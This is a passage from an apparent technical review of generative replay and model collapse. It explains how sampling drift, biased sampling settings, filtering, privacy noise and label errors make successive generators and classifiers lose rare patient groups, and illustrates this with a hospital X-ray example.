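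They then replaced exact copying with a small neural network that learned to predict a 30-state Markov chain, a random sequence in which each state depends only on the one before. After training on real sequences, the network trained in each round on 100,000 samples of its own predictions, until one state had permanently disappeared from the sequences. This took an average of 310.5 rounds over 100 runs with different random seeds. The times again matched the predicted distribution, as they did in experiments with 20,000 and 50,000 samples per round.

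This is good evidence that drift can determine how quickly a trained model loses rare groups. The evidence is less precise than it looks, though, because with 100 runs the statistical test could miss a gap of more than ten percentage points between the predicted and observed curves. The task was also easy, and a network with plenty of data and only 30 states to learn comes close to the exact copying that the formula assumes.

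The formula becomes less accurate when samples are few because it treats changes in whole numbers of images as smooth. In a simulation with five equally common states, Benati and colleagues detected differences from the predicted distribution below 200 samples per round, and the first state was lost somewhat earlier than predicted. At 200 samples, each of those states began with 40, whereas the 2% group has only 4, so its 45% risk of loss after ten rounds is a rough estimate.

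### Sampling error among other errors

Shumailov and colleagues had already identified finite sampling as the main cause of model collapse. They distinguish three sources of error. Statistical approximation error comes from the finite number of samples and disappears as that number goes to infinity. Functional expressivity error occurs when the model cannot represent the true distribution, however much data it gets. Functional approximation error comes from the training procedure, for example from the choice of loss function or the optimiser's bias towards certain solutions. They regard the statistical error as primary because it would cause collapse even if the other two were absent, as they are in the exact-copying generator above.

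All three are present in a real generator, and they can counteract each other. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, measured how far trained networks depart from the Wright-Fisher model by running several kinds through the same loop of sampling and retraining. Two networks that generate sequences, one recurrent and one feedforward, lost rare items more slowly than drift predicts because they smooth the distribution, giving some probability to items that never appeared in their training samples. An image autoencoder instead concentrated probability on its most common outputs. Trained only on its own images of handwritten digits, it went from thirty distinguishable kinds of image to one within fifteen generations.

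Gilestro's results contradict Benati and colleagues' suggestion that their formula can predict when rare events vanish "regardless of the model used". The formula is better understood as a baseline from which a given generator departs in one direction or the other. Gilestro could reproduce both departures by adding a single adjustable term to the copying step, which makes them measurable, but they have to be measured separately for each type of generator.

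Smoothing resembles biological mutation, which creates new variants while drift removes old ones. According to Iglesias-Ramas and colleagues, the two processes eventually balance at a level of diversity that depends on the mutation rate multiplied by the population size. With smoothing, a generator can produce a group again after its share has fallen to zero. Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024) make a similar point about images in *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*. An image generator works with a nearly continuous space of pixel combinations, so it can produce combinations it has never seen, whereas a model that only counts words cannot bring back a lost word.

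A generator's ability to recombine features gives rare groups only limited protection. A generator that has lost a small group might still combine features of other patients into a scan that resembles one from that group. But it has no data on how the disease looks in that group, so the scan would be medically right only by luck. Gilestro found that the smoothing networks retained spurious items, and warns that a network can keep every kind of item in badly wrong proportions. Counting how many kinds survive therefore overstates how well such a generator has preserved the original data.

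Groups that survive can also lose internal variety. Suresh and colleagues found that when a generator fits a normal distribution to *n* samples per round, the spread shrinks towards zero over a number of rounds roughly proportional to *n*. If a generator fitted each group separately, a group with 20 images would typically keep 77% of its spread after ten rounds, while the other 980 images would keep 99.5% of theirs. Real generators share what they learn across groups, which probably reduces the difference.

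### Drift when new tasks keep arriving

In continual learning, the fate of a rare group also depends on whether later tasks contain it. If hospitals B and C also treat patients from the group, their real images can reintroduce it after it has been lost by chance. No new images of the group arrive if only hospital A treats these patients.

Suppose every hospital supplies 10,000 images, and only hospital A's include any from the group, with 200. If the learner replays 10,000 images for each old hospital, the expected number from the group stays at 200, and the risk of losing the group by the tenth hospital is negligible.

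If the learner instead replays 10,000 images in total at each hospital, the expected number of the group's images halves at every hospital after B, as the last section described, and is about 0.8 at the tenth. A single draw with that expected number would contain none of the group's images 46% of the time. The actual chance is about 60%, because the group may already have vanished at an earlier hospital. The extra 14 points come from accumulated sampling error and the rest from the mixing ratio. Balanced replay removes nearly all of both effects here because it keeps the number of images high.

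Drawing more replay samples slows the loss of rare groups whether or not the mixture is balanced. If the learner draws fresh samples at every training step, *N* is the total number drawn during the round, which may be much larger than the dataset.

Another option is to keep several old generators and draw from all of them. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) simulated this by training each new model on the output of the last few models instead of only the latest one. Using more past models delayed total collapse but did not prevent it, since eventually all the models in use had already drifted. The deterioration levelled off only when real data stayed in the training pool.

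### When the change has a direction

Drift is as likely to raise a share as to lower it, and larger samples reduce it. Neither is true when the generator's settings favour some outputs over others. Yoon and colleagues studied such a case in Stable Diffusion 1.5, a public model that generates images from written prompts. They fine-tuned it on real images, generated one new image for each prompt, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the new images. They repeated this for six rounds.

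Image quality began to fall in the third round on all four image sets, which included Pokémon drawings and photographs of celebrities. Two or three rounds later, the pictures were unrecognisable. Enlarging the sample by generating several images per prompt did not prevent this. Because every round started from the same pretrained model, the damage must have passed from one round to the next through the images.

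The setting that mattered most was the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt steers the image. At each step of generation, the model computes one adjustment that uses the prompt and one that ignores it, then combines them:

$$\text{adjustment}=\text{without prompt}+s\,(\text{with prompt}-\text{without prompt})$$

A high scale *s* gives images that match the prompt closely but are less varied. At 7.5, a common choice, the images developed saturated colours and repetitive patterns over the rounds, while at 1.0 they became blurred. The images degraded most slowly at about 2.5 for the drawings and 1.5 for the photographs.

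Yoon and colleagues explain this with a model that geneticists use for quantitative traits, such as height or milk yield. Suppose that a farmer breeds only from the cows that give the most milk. If μₜ is the average yield of the herd and μ′ₜ the average of the cows selected, the next generation's average is

$$\mu_{t+1}=\mu_t+h_t^2\,(\mu'_t-\mu_t)$$

where *h*² is the heritability, the part of the variation that offspring inherit. Yoon and colleagues proved that if selection removes more from one end of the distribution than from the other, the average eventually moves by a constant amount in every round. The variance, meanwhile, settles at a level above zero. This differs from drift, which has no preferred direction and in the end removes all variation.

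For images, their trait is the amount of fine detail, which they measured from the high-frequency part of each image. They modelled a guidance scale of 7.5 as keeping only the 5% of images with the most detail, 2.5 as keeping half with a slight preference for more detail, and 1.0 as keeping the 30% with the least detail. The resulting curves follow the measured detail closely over six rounds. They seem to have chosen these percentages to fit the measurements, so the agreement shows that selection can describe the change but does not confirm a prediction made in advance.

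Yoon and colleagues did not look at groups of people, but their findings have a consequence for groups in replay. If a group's scans come from an older machine and contain less fine detail, a setting that favours detail under-represents that group in every round. Drawing more samples would only reproduce this bias more precisely. A generator can also under-produce rare cases without any such setting, for reasons given in the next section.

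### Why averages over runs hide the loss

Researchers usually repeat an experiment with several random seeds and report the average, but this average is misleading for drift. If a developer repeats ten rounds of replay 100 times, with 200 samples per round, the group's average share over all the runs will be close to the original 2%. Yet by the formula, the group has vanished in about 45 of the runs, and its average share in the other 55 has risen to 3.6%. After forty rounds, the group has vanished in about 82 runs, and its average share in the remaining 18 is 11%.

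A hospital uses the classifier from a single run, so patients whose group is under-represented in that run don't benefit if another run would have over-represented it. Averaging accuracy over runs also hides this problem, especially when there are several small groups, because different runs lose different ones. Each group's average accuracy may then fall only moderately even if nearly every run fails some group badly.

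Overall measures of diversity do not reveal the loss either. Geneticists often use heterozygosity, which in this setting is the probability that two randomly chosen samples belong to different groups. Under drift, its expected value falls by a fraction 1/*N* per round. With 1,000 samples per round, 96% of it remains after forty rounds, but a group that started at 2% has a 37% chance of being gone by then. Common groups account for most of the diversity, so losing a rare one barely changes the measure.

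The spread of a fitted normal distribution behaves the same way. In the version that Suresh and colleagues analysed, the variance averaged over all possible runs stays constant, although it shrinks towards zero in each individual run. A few runs with very large variance offset the many in which it has nearly disappeared. The proportion of runs that lost a rare group is therefore more informative than the group's average share, and the number of the group's images in the run the hospital will use is more informative still.

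## Why generators produce too few rare examples

The third premise of the equivalence argument is that the generator reproduces the past inputs. Besides the random losses described in the last section, many generators make a systematic error that lowers a rare group's share in every round. If the generator in each round produces a group 20% less often than it appears in the training data, a 2% group falls to about 0.2% after ten rounds, however many samples the learner draws per round.

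A developer can tell systematic losses from chance losses by training the generator several times with different random seeds, because only systematic losses fall on the same groups each time.

A group can also keep its share of the generated images but have poor coverage, meaning that the images show only part of the group's real variety. Conditional replay can set the number of images per class, but it does not improve coverage. Mode dropping occurs when a whole cluster of similar examples (a mode) is missing from the output.

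### Few examples and limited capacity

A small group has as little weight in the generator's average loss as in the solver's. Suppose a group makes up 2% of the data and the generator can learn only one more detail. Training will favour a detail that lowers everyone else's loss by 0.03 over one that lowers the group's loss by 1, because the first reduces the average more.

Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, separated the effect of small samples from that of models too simple to represent a group. They generated tables of records with models that learn which attributes depend on which others. In artificial data with two groups, reducing one group from half the records to a tenth made the synthetic records less faithful to that group with every method they compared. Giving one group more complicated dependencies also made its synthetic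 records less faithful when the method was too simple to represent them, even if the groups were equally large. The loss was greatest when the smaller group also had the more complicated dependencies.

They then used nearly 490,000 US census records, in which white people outnumber Black people by about ten to one. They measured error as the percentage of a group's synthetic records that would have to change for the frequencies to match the real ones, averaged over pairs of attributes. When each attribute could depend on at most two others, the error was 5.7% for white men and 15.6% for Black men. Increasing the model's capacity by allowing four reduced these errors to 3.3% and 10.1%, but still left a wide gap.

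Image generators have the same difficulty. *CORAL* (Rodriguez, Stromberg and colleagues, 2025) trained a diffusion model, which makes an image by removing noise step by step, on a version of CIFAR-10 with 5,000 airplanes but only 50 trucks. The model accepts class labels, so it can produce any number of trucks on request. But its images of rare classes were less varied and included features of common classes. The network's internal representations of rare and common classes also overlapped heavily. The overlap was much smaller with a balanced dataset that had few images per class, so being rare relative to other classes seems to do harm beyond that of having few examples. This comparison relies on two-dimensional plots of the representations, which can distort distances, but adding a loss term that kept the classes apart improved both quality and variety.

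A generator given only a handful of examples of a class may do little more than copy them. In an example from *Contrastive Conditional-Unconditional Alignment for Long-tailed Diffusion Model* (2025), a standard diffusion model had five training images of worms, and most of the worms it generated were close to those five. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) reports similar collapse in StyleGAN2, a widely used GAN, on rare classes of ImageNet. A modified version produced varied images even for classes with five or six examples, by reusing features learned from common classes. A few examples can therefore be enough if the rest of the data supply the right features, which may not be the case for a medical group whose disease looks unusual.

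Copying also gets worse over successive rounds of training. In *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a series of diffusion models, each only on its predecessor's images. With 32,768 original images, the early models produced new images and the later ones mostly copied their training data. With 1,024, copying began in the first round. They trace the change to the training images, which became tightly clustered even though their number stayed the same. They varied the size of the whole dataset, so their results only suggest what would happen to a small group within a large one.

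Stopping training early can prevent copying, but a stopping point that suits one class may leave another half-learned. In *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics*, Nicoletti, Ma and colleagues (2026) analysed a mathematical model of diffusion training and found that the variety within a class mattered more than its frequency. More varied classes were learned first, although imbalance could reverse the order. Their experiments with a standard diffusion network on Fashion-MNIST showed the same qualitative pattern.

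They also found that a very rare class takes shape later in the generation of each image. For data with *N* dimensions and a class whose share is *N*^(−*a*), the class becomes distinguishable when the remaining noise level corresponds to time

$$t\approx\frac{1-a}{2}\ln N$$

where larger *t* means more noise and generation runs towards *t* = 0. With 10,000 dimensions, common classes emerge when the image retains about 1% of its original signal strength. A class with a 1% share emerges only at about 10%, ignoring constants that the theory leaves open. By then the model may already have settled on features of a common class, which would fit the borrowing that Rodriguez and colleagues observed.

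### Objectives that tolerate missing groups

How much a missing group costs the generator depends on its training objective. A common measure of the difference between a real distribution *p* and a generated distribution *q* is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

Maximum-likelihood training, the usual method for language models, minimises KL(*p*‖*q*), where *p* is the distribution of the real data and *q* is the generator's distribution. Swapping *p* and *q* gives a different objective, KL(*q*‖*p*). Suppose the real data contain 95% majority cases and 5% rare ones, and the generator produces only majority cases. KL(*p*‖*q*) is then infinite, because *q* gives zero probability to the rare cases. But KL(*q*‖*p*) is only ln(1/0.95), or about 0.05, because it averages over the generator's output, which never includes a rare case.

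Both divergences are zero for a perfect generator, so the choice between them matters when the generator cannot match the data exactly. Suppose a measurement is normally distributed around 0 in the majority and around 6 in the rare group, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. A generator that can produce only one normal distribution might copy the majority and ignore the rare group, or it might match the overall mean and variance with a wider distribution (mean 0.3, standard deviation 1.65).

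| Generator | KL(*p*‖*q*) | KL(*q*‖*p*) |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the majority only | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Covers both groups | 0.30 | 0.35 |

The wide distribution scores better on the first objective, and a distribution that drops the rare group scores better on the second. The wide distribution is also inaccurate. It puts about 5% of its samples above 3, the midpoint between the groups, but only 0.2% above 5, where 4.2% of the real data lie. Most of its apparent rare cases resemble neither group. Maximum likelihood therefore protects against omitting the rare group completely, but the rare cases the model generates can still be wrong.

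Adversarial training, the method that Shin and colleagues used for replay, gives weaker protection. The discriminator (the network that classifies images as real or generated) is trained on equal numbers of each. If a generator is perfect except that it omits a 5% group, only the real images of that group reveal the error, and they make up 2.5% of the discriminator's training images. The best possible discriminator would be right 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The generator also gets feedback only on images it produces, so if none of them resembles the missing group, the feedback gives little indication of how to restore it.

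*Imperfect ImaGANation* (Jain, Olmo et al., 2020) measured the result on 17,245 photographs of engineering professors. People judged 50 real faces and 150 generated by each of two GANs. The older design, DCGAN, reduced the share of faces with mostly feminine features from 20% to 6.7%, and the share with non-white skin from 24% to 1.3%. ProGAN, a newer design, showed no clear loss of feminine faces but reduced the non-white share to 11.3%. With only 50 real faces, the original 24% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so there is some doubt about ProGAN's reduction in the non-white share but not about DCGAN's.

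A generator can produce too few examples of a group that is not rare in its training data. *On the Fairness of Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2021) describes GANs that were trained on balanced groups of house-number images but produced unbalanced ones.

### Generators that nearly preserve the shares

Two later studies found much smaller changes. In *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race* (2022), Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues trained StyleGAN2-ADA, a version of StyleGAN2 for limited data, on face photographs with several racial mixes. When they sampled without any setting to improve quality, the proportions of faces that people perceived as Black and white matched the training data within the margin of error. This is good evidence against losses as large as DCGAN's, but they labelled about 1,000 generated faces per model, too few to reliably distinguish a 4% share from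 a 3% share. If a group lost a quarter of its share like this in every round, it would fall from 4% to 0.2% after ten rounds.

*Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examined dozens of attributes of faces and clothes in 10,000 generated images per model. For clear-cut attributes such as eyeglasses, the largest diffusion model tested changed the share of images with the attribute by an average of 0.71 percentage points for faces and 0.98 for clothes. For attributes without a clear boundary, such as "young", the averages were 3.25 and 4.73 points. Part of that larger change depends on the threshold the classifier uses to label the images.

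The changes in group shares were larger than sampling noise, and runs with different random seeds generally ended with the same shares, which is consistent with a systematic error. A smaller diffusion model and a GAN both changed the shares more than the large diffusion model did, although the GAN's images scored about as well on quality. A developer who chooses a replay generator by image quality could therefore pick the one that distorts group shares more.

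These average changes are small for common attributes, but a change of 0.7 points is about a third of a group with a 2% share. Zhang and colleagues report the average size of the changes but not their direction, so their results don't establish whether rare attributes usually become rarer. They also measured only one round.

### Sampling settings that favour typical output

Even a generator that has learned the right shares can produce the wrong ones, because developers often adjust sampling to get more typical output. The simplest setting is temperature. Sampling at temperature *T* raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one. With two groups, a rare group's share *p* becomes *p*′, where

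$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If the next generator learns *p*′ exactly and samples at the same temperature, it multiplies the log-odds by 1/*T* again. At *T* = 0.7, a group that starts at 10% falls to 4.2% after one round, 1.1% after two and 0.2% after three.

In the hospital example, the 2% group would fall to 0.38% in the first round, 0.035% in the second and 0.001% in the third. With 10,000 samples per round, the expected number of images from this group in the third round is 0.1. At that sample size, chance alone would almost never remove the group within ten rounds.

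Replay also under-represents a group that appears at every hospital. Suppose the group makes up 2% of each hospital's new data, half of every mixture is new, and the learner samples replay at *T* = 0.7. The group's share of the mixture settles at about 1.1%, and over nine tenths of its images come from the current hospital, so the classifier trains on very few examples of how these patients looked at earlier hospitals.

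As *T* approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable option. In the two-group case, the smaller group disappears in one round.

Temperature in a language model only resembles this example, because it applies to each token (a word or part of a word) in turn, and no single token usually decides which group a text is about. The effect on a rare group depends on how probability is spread across words. Suppose one word with probability 10% introduces the rare group, while 90 words with probability 1% each introduce the majority. At *T* = 0.7, the rare group's share rises to 23%, because its single word is the most probable. Low temperature favours groups whose probability is concentrated in a few words, so a rare group whose texts are all alike can gain share from a varied majority.

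GANs have a comparable setting called truncation, which moves the generator's internal code for each image towards the average code. Maluleke and colleagues tested it on a model trained on a popular set of face photographs, 4% of which showed people perceived as Black. At a truncation level of 0.5, where 1 means no truncation, none of the generated faces that people labelled were perceived as Black. In a model trained on 80% Black and 20% white faces, truncation instead increased the proportion of Black faces. Truncation makes the output more typical of the training data, so it can harm different groups at different hospitals.

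The guidance scale *s*, which Yoon and colleagues varied, can also shrink a rare group. When the request is for a class, a diffusion model samples images roughly in proportion to

$$p(x)\,p(\text{class}\mid x)^s$$

where *s* = 1 is ordinary conditional sampling. Suppose that 2% of disease images come from a rare group, and that the model assigns the disease label with probability 0.9 to the majority's disease images but 0.6 to the group's, because its disease is harder to see. At *s* = 2 the group's share of generated disease images is 1.3%, and at 7.5 it is 0.15%. Real diffusion samplers follow this formula only approximately, but the example illustrates how a developer can request equal numbers of each diagnosis and still lose the patients who are hardest to diagnose.

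### What biased sampling does over many rounds

*Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) puts these settings on one scale, a sampling-bias parameter λ that is 1 for unbiased sampling and 0 when the generator produces only its most typical output. For GANs, λ is the truncation level. For diffusion models, it is 1/*s*, where *s* is the guidance scale, so a guidance scale of 7.5 corresponds to a λ of 0.13. For a normal distribution, sampling uses λ times the fitted variance, so each round multiplies the expected variance by λ. At λ = 0.8, the expected variance falls to 11% of its original value after ten rounds, however many samples the learner draws.

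Researchers trained each new model from scratch on images from the previous one. They measured image quality by precision, the fraction of generated images that lie close to real ones, and coverage by recall, the fraction of real images that lie close to generated ones.

With unbiased sampling, precision and recall both fell over the rounds. With biased sampling (λ = 0.7 for StyleGAN2 faces and 0.5 for a diffusion model of MNIST digits), precision improved but recall fell faster than without the bias. At λ = 0.8, the diffusion model's digits remained legible, but within ten generations they had contracted around one version of each digit, and recall was zero. Because the model was conditioned on class, counting the digits in each class would not have revealed this loss. Removing the bias did not solve the problem, because unbiased sampling produced illegible digits by the tenth generation.

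Keeping the original training images in every round only slowed the decline, but adding enough fresh real images each round prevented it. Alemohammad and colleagues did not measure each group's share of the images, so their results show a loss of variety but not which groups lost the most.

### Filtering with a local reference

Developers may also generate more samples than they need and keep the best. Which samples they keep depends on how the filter measures quality. At hospital C, the only real images available for comparison are the hospital's own. A filter that keeps the replayed images most similar to those will discard accurate images of patients whom only hospital A treated.

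*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for institutions, such as hospitals, that cannot pool their data. The paper proves that, for normal distributions, choosing samples close to a fixed local target eventually reduces the variance to zero, even if the learner keeps all the data from earlier rounds. Without this filter, keeping all the data would prevent the collapse.

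In one study, a diffusion model generated 200,000 candidate images per round and a filter kept 50,000. When the reference set contained only airplanes, the training set quickly became less diverse. In another experiment in the study, ten parties had reference sets with unequal mixes of classes. After ten rounds on CIFAR-10, choosing images near the centre of a local reference set gave a recall of 0.35, compared with 0.48 for choosing at random. Scoring images against references from all ten parties, without sharing the raw data, gave 0.58.

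Filtering did help when the parties' reference sets were representative. On face photographs, even a skewed reference set gave better recall than random choice (0.46 against 0.28). Qiao and colleagues suggest this is because faces share much of their structure. Chest X-rays do too, so a local filter might do less damage there than on CIFAR-10, though it could still reject a rare sign of disease as an error.

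### Privacy noise and small groups

A generator can leak details about the people in its training data, so hospitals may require differential privacy. This guarantee limits how much one person's record can change the probability of any output. The parameter ε sets the limit, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy and more noise.

The noise added to a count doesn't depend on the size of the group. Suppose a developer divides a budget of ε = 1 equally among ten counts. The usual noise has a standard deviation of about 14 per count. At hospital A, this is 0.14% of the 9,800 majority images but 7% of the smaller group's 200. If only ten of those 200 show a certain form of the disease, the standard deviation is larger than the count.

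During training, image generators usually cap how much any one example can change the model, then add noise. The noise is random, but the cap systematically reduces the influence of unusual examples when they would otherwise change the model most.

Andrey and colleagues measured the effect of noise on their census records. These are the errors for AIM, the most accurate of their methods, using the same measure as before:

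| Model | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for everyone, no noise | 3.2% | 3.5% | 12.0% | 11.2% |
| One for everyone, ε = 1 | 2.9% | 3.0% | 8.6% | 8.8% |
| One per group, no noise | 1.6% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| One per group, ε = 1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 8.1% | 8.5% |

The gap between Black and white people exists even without noise, so privacy protection is not its only cause. Separate models removed most of the gap but were also the most sensitive to noise, which added about 1 point to their errors for white people and over 5 points for Black people. The single model appears to do better with noise, but the noiseless version is the researchers' own variant of AIM, so that comparison may reflect other differences between the two programs.

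More faithful records didn't always make better training data. With MST, a simpler method, separate noiseless models reduced the error for Black men from 16.0% to 6.9%. Yet when an income classifier was trained on those records, its score for ranking Black men correctly was 16 points lower than with real training data, compared with 8 points lower for the single model's records. Andrey and colleagues suspect that the separate models missed relationships that mattered for predicting income.

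### When a rare group gains share

Some errors increase a rare group's share instead. At a temperature above 1, the same formula raises the share towards one half. With *T* = 1.2, a 10% group rises to 14%, 18% and 22% in three rounds. Smoothing, which Gilestro observed in networks that generate sequences, can have a similar effect. If a generator redistributes 5% of its probability evenly among ten kinds of image in each round, a 2% kind rises to 2.4% after one round and 5.2% after ten.

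The extra images may be inaccurate, like the spurious items that Gilestro found. A high temperature makes every improbable output more likely, including malformed scans. A classifier that counts groups in the output might assign some of these scans to the rare group. The group would then appear to have recovered while its real coverage was still falling.

Privacy noise can also inflate very small groups. The noise can push a small count below zero, and programs commonly replace negative counts with zero, which removes the largest downward errors but keeps the upward ones. With the noise from the earlier example, a group of two patients would have an average count of about six after this replacement, and the generator would have to produce the extra patients from what it had learned about everyone else.

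## How labels and class content drift

The fourth premise of the equivalence argument is that the old solver's labels are correct. Even when a replay set contains every class and group in the right proportion, the next solver can learn errors from it if some images are mislabeled or no longer look like their class.

### How mistakes become training targets

In Shin and colleagues' procedure, the old solver labels every replayed image. If it labels a sick patient's scan as healthy, the next solver trains on "healthy" as the correct answer. The doctors' diagnoses stayed at hospital A, so no later round can correct the mistake.

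Researchers still label replay data this way. *DR.WILSS* (2026), a method for assigning a class to every pixel of an image, generates replay images with Stable Diffusion and labels them with the learner's model. It also adapts Stable Diffusion to each class using only the ten training images closest to the class average, which favours typical members of the class even before labelling.

Suppose that hospital A's solver mislabels 2% of the majority's images and 20% of the small group's, because the disease is harder to see in that group. A simple model of what happens next needs four assumptions:

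- The generator reproduces the images perfectly and in the right proportions.
- There are two possible labels, and each solver passes on only its best guess.
- No new real images of these patients arrive.
- Each new solver reproduces its training labels except for fresh mistakes. It makes these at the same rate as the first solver, whether or not the training label was right.

If ε is the rate of fresh mistakes, the fraction of wrong replay labels in round *t* is *e*ₜ, where

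$$e_1=\varepsilon,\qquad e_{t+1}=e_t(1-\varepsilon)+(1-e_t)\,\varepsilon,\qquad e_t=\tfrac12\big[1-(1-2\varepsilon)^t\big]$$

| Round | Wrong labels, majority | Wrong labels, small group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 3.9% | 32.0% |
| 3 | 5.8% | 39.2% |

With two labels, a 50% error rate is no better than chance. The factor (1 − 2ε)^*t* measures how much better the labels are than chance, on a scale where perfect labels score 1. Over the three rounds, it falls from 0.96 to 0.88 for the majority and from 0.60 to 0.22 for the small group. The majority's labels remain almost as useful as before. Only 6.4% of all labels are wrong in the third round, so the overall error rate barely reflects the small group's loss.

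The last assumption matters most, because a solver that copied its training labels exactly would keep the error rates at 2% and 20%. If the wrong labels were scattered among many similar images with correct labels, training could even average some of them out. But a solver often fails on a group for a systematic reason, such as a faint form of the disease. Similar images then share a wrong label, and averaging cannot correct it.

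*The Rich Get Richer* (Zhu, Luo and Liu, 2021) found a similar divergence in semi-supervised learning, where a model learns from a few labelled images and from its own labels for many unlabelled ones. With 25 labelled images for each of CIFAR-10's ten classes, accuracy on automobiles started high and kept improving, while accuracy on dogs stayed low. With 185 labelled images spread unevenly over the classes, accuracy on dogs fell. Classes the model already recognised well got better labels and so gained more from the extra training. Replay is a harsher setting, because a semi-supervised learner keeps its true labels and trains only on real images.

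### Why picking the likeliest label adds bias

Labels can also drift when the solver makes no avoidable mistakes. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, give the example of photographs of female health workers. Two thirds of the women are nurses and one third are doctors, but the photographs contain no clue to which is which. The most accurate classifier labels them all as nurses, and the next model trained on those labels learns that none of these women are doctors. A classifier that drew its labels at random, with "nurse" two thirds of the time, would make more mistakes but preserve the proportions.

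The same thing could happen with X-rays. Suppose 70% of majority patients with a certain shadow have a disease, compared with 40% of small-group patients with the same shadow, and the solver can tell the two groups apart. If it always picks the more likely label, the next solver learns that every majority patient with the shadow has the disease and that no small-group patient with it does. Training the next solver on the full probabilities avoids this.

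Taori and Hashimoto proved a limit on how far such bias can grow. In their setting, each round adds *m* examples labelled by people and *k* labelled by the current model, and a new model trains on everything collected so far. Bias can be any chosen statistic of the labels, such as the fraction of images labelled "disease". A training method is consistently calibrated if this statistic in the model's predictions stays, on average, within δ of its value in the training labels, whatever those labels are. The bias then never moves further from its original value than

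$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

In the long run, models supply a fraction *k*/(*m* + *k*) of the labels. These labels have the models' deviation *B*, while the human labels have none. Training adds at most δ, so *B* is at most *Bk*/(*m* + *k*) + δ, which rearranges to the limit above. The limit is 2δ if models supply half of the new labels and 5δ if they supply 80%.

Sampling from accurately learned probabilities keeps δ small. Picking the likeliest label gives no such guarantee, as the nurses and doctors illustrate.

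For an old task in generative replay, *m* is usually zero, so the theorem sets no finite limit on the deviation. Each solver can add up to δ to the deviation it inherited, so a δ of one percentage point could become ten points after ten rounds. A group that appears at every hospital does get new human labels, which limit the bias. But the theorem also assumes that the inputs come from the same distribution in every round, which isn't true of hospitals with different scanners. δ also has to be small for the group in question, because a solver can predict the right overall rate of disease and still be far off for 2% of the patients.

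Their experiments produced both stable and unstable loops. Using photographs of people's activities, they tracked the categories in which 60% to 80% of the people were labelled female. The average was 70%, but the first model already predicted 90%. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97% when models supplied 80% of the new labels and 95% when they supplied half. In categories with mostly men, predictions of "female" fell below 10%, so the models under-predicted the less common gender in both cases.

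Image classification was much more stable. Half of the training images showed dogs, and over 90 rounds with 80% model labels, the share of images classified as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points. These classifiers also picked the most likely label, so doing that removes the guarantee but doesn't always cause drift. To explain the stability, Taori and Hashimoto cite earlier findings that networks which fit their training data completely tend to reproduce its label proportions on ambiguous inputs.

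In text generation, the amount of drift depended strongly on the sampling method. The researchers repeatedly fine-tuned a small GPT-2 model to complete sentences, with the model writing 80% of the new examples, and counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. After 13 rounds, the average number per completion had risen from 0.4 to 0.6 with nucleus sampling, which draws from the more probable words, and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation. The beam search result exceeded the predicted limit, which relied on an estimate of δ from the first model.

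### What imperfect replay does to the likelihood

Zverev, Koepke and Henriques (2025), in *On the Dangers of Bootstrapping Generation for Continual Learning and Beyond*, argue that replay eventually fails whatever the generator. They begin with maximum likelihood. Let θ be the parameters of a model trained on all the real data, and θ̂ those of a model trained after synthetic data have replaced the first dataset, *D*₁. The bias is the average difference between the two models' log-likelihoods on real data:

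$$\text{bias}=\mathbb{E}_{p_D}\!\left[\ln\frac{p_{\hat\theta}(D_1)}{p_\theta(D_1)}\right]$$

This form leaves out any change on the other datasets. The bias is zero if both models give the real *D*₁ the same probability, and negative if the synthetic data have lowered that probability. For example, if θ̂ halves the probability of every image from the 2% group, the log-likelihood of each of those images falls by 0.69, but the average over all of *D*₁ falls by only 0.014. The probability of images from a small group can therefore fall sharply while the overall bias stays close to zero.

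They also derive the variance of the log-likelihood over real examples. This variance rises when some real images lose much more probability than others, as happens when a generator neglects a rare group. Contrary to their conclusion, lower probabilities on *D*₁ do not always increase it. Halving the probability of every image, for example, subtracts the same constant from every log-likelihood and leaves the variance unchanged.

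These expressions show that inaccurate replay data make a model fit the real data less well. They don't show how much worse the fit gets or prove that it worsens from round to round, so the evidence for collapse comes mainly from the experiments.

### Flower images over successive rounds

Zverev and colleagues trained two kinds of generator, DDPM (a standard diffusion model) and StyleGANv2, on Flower102, a set of photographs of 102 kinds of flower. Each generator then produced a synthetic dataset as large as the original, trained further on that dataset alone, and repeated the cycle. They ran the experiment with and without class labels.

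The Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures image drift by comparing the features of two image sets, and is lower when the sets are more alike. By this measure, the synthetic flowers eventually became as distant from the real flowers in Flower102 as the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10 are. A version of FID calculated separately for each class also rose. A different measure, which compares images and labels together, stayed stable for StyleGANv2 even as its image quality declined, so the apparent amount of drift depends on the measure.

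To test the labels, they trained a new classifier on each round's synthetic images and tested it on real flowers. Its accuracy fell almost to the level of random guessing within a few rounds. They conclude that labels drift faster than images. The generator produced each image from a class label, so no old solver was involved. Conditional replay therefore avoids the old solver's mistakes, but it can still produce images that don't match their labels, such as a daisy for the label "rose".

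The collapse in accuracy is strong evidence that the synthetic data had become useless for training, but weaker evidence about the labels. A classifier can also fail on real flowers because its training images were distorted, even if every label matched its image. Checking the synthetic images with a classifier trained on real flowers would have helped to separate label errors from image distortion. FID and accuracy have no common scale, so it is also hard to say which changed faster.

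### Whether collapse is inevitable

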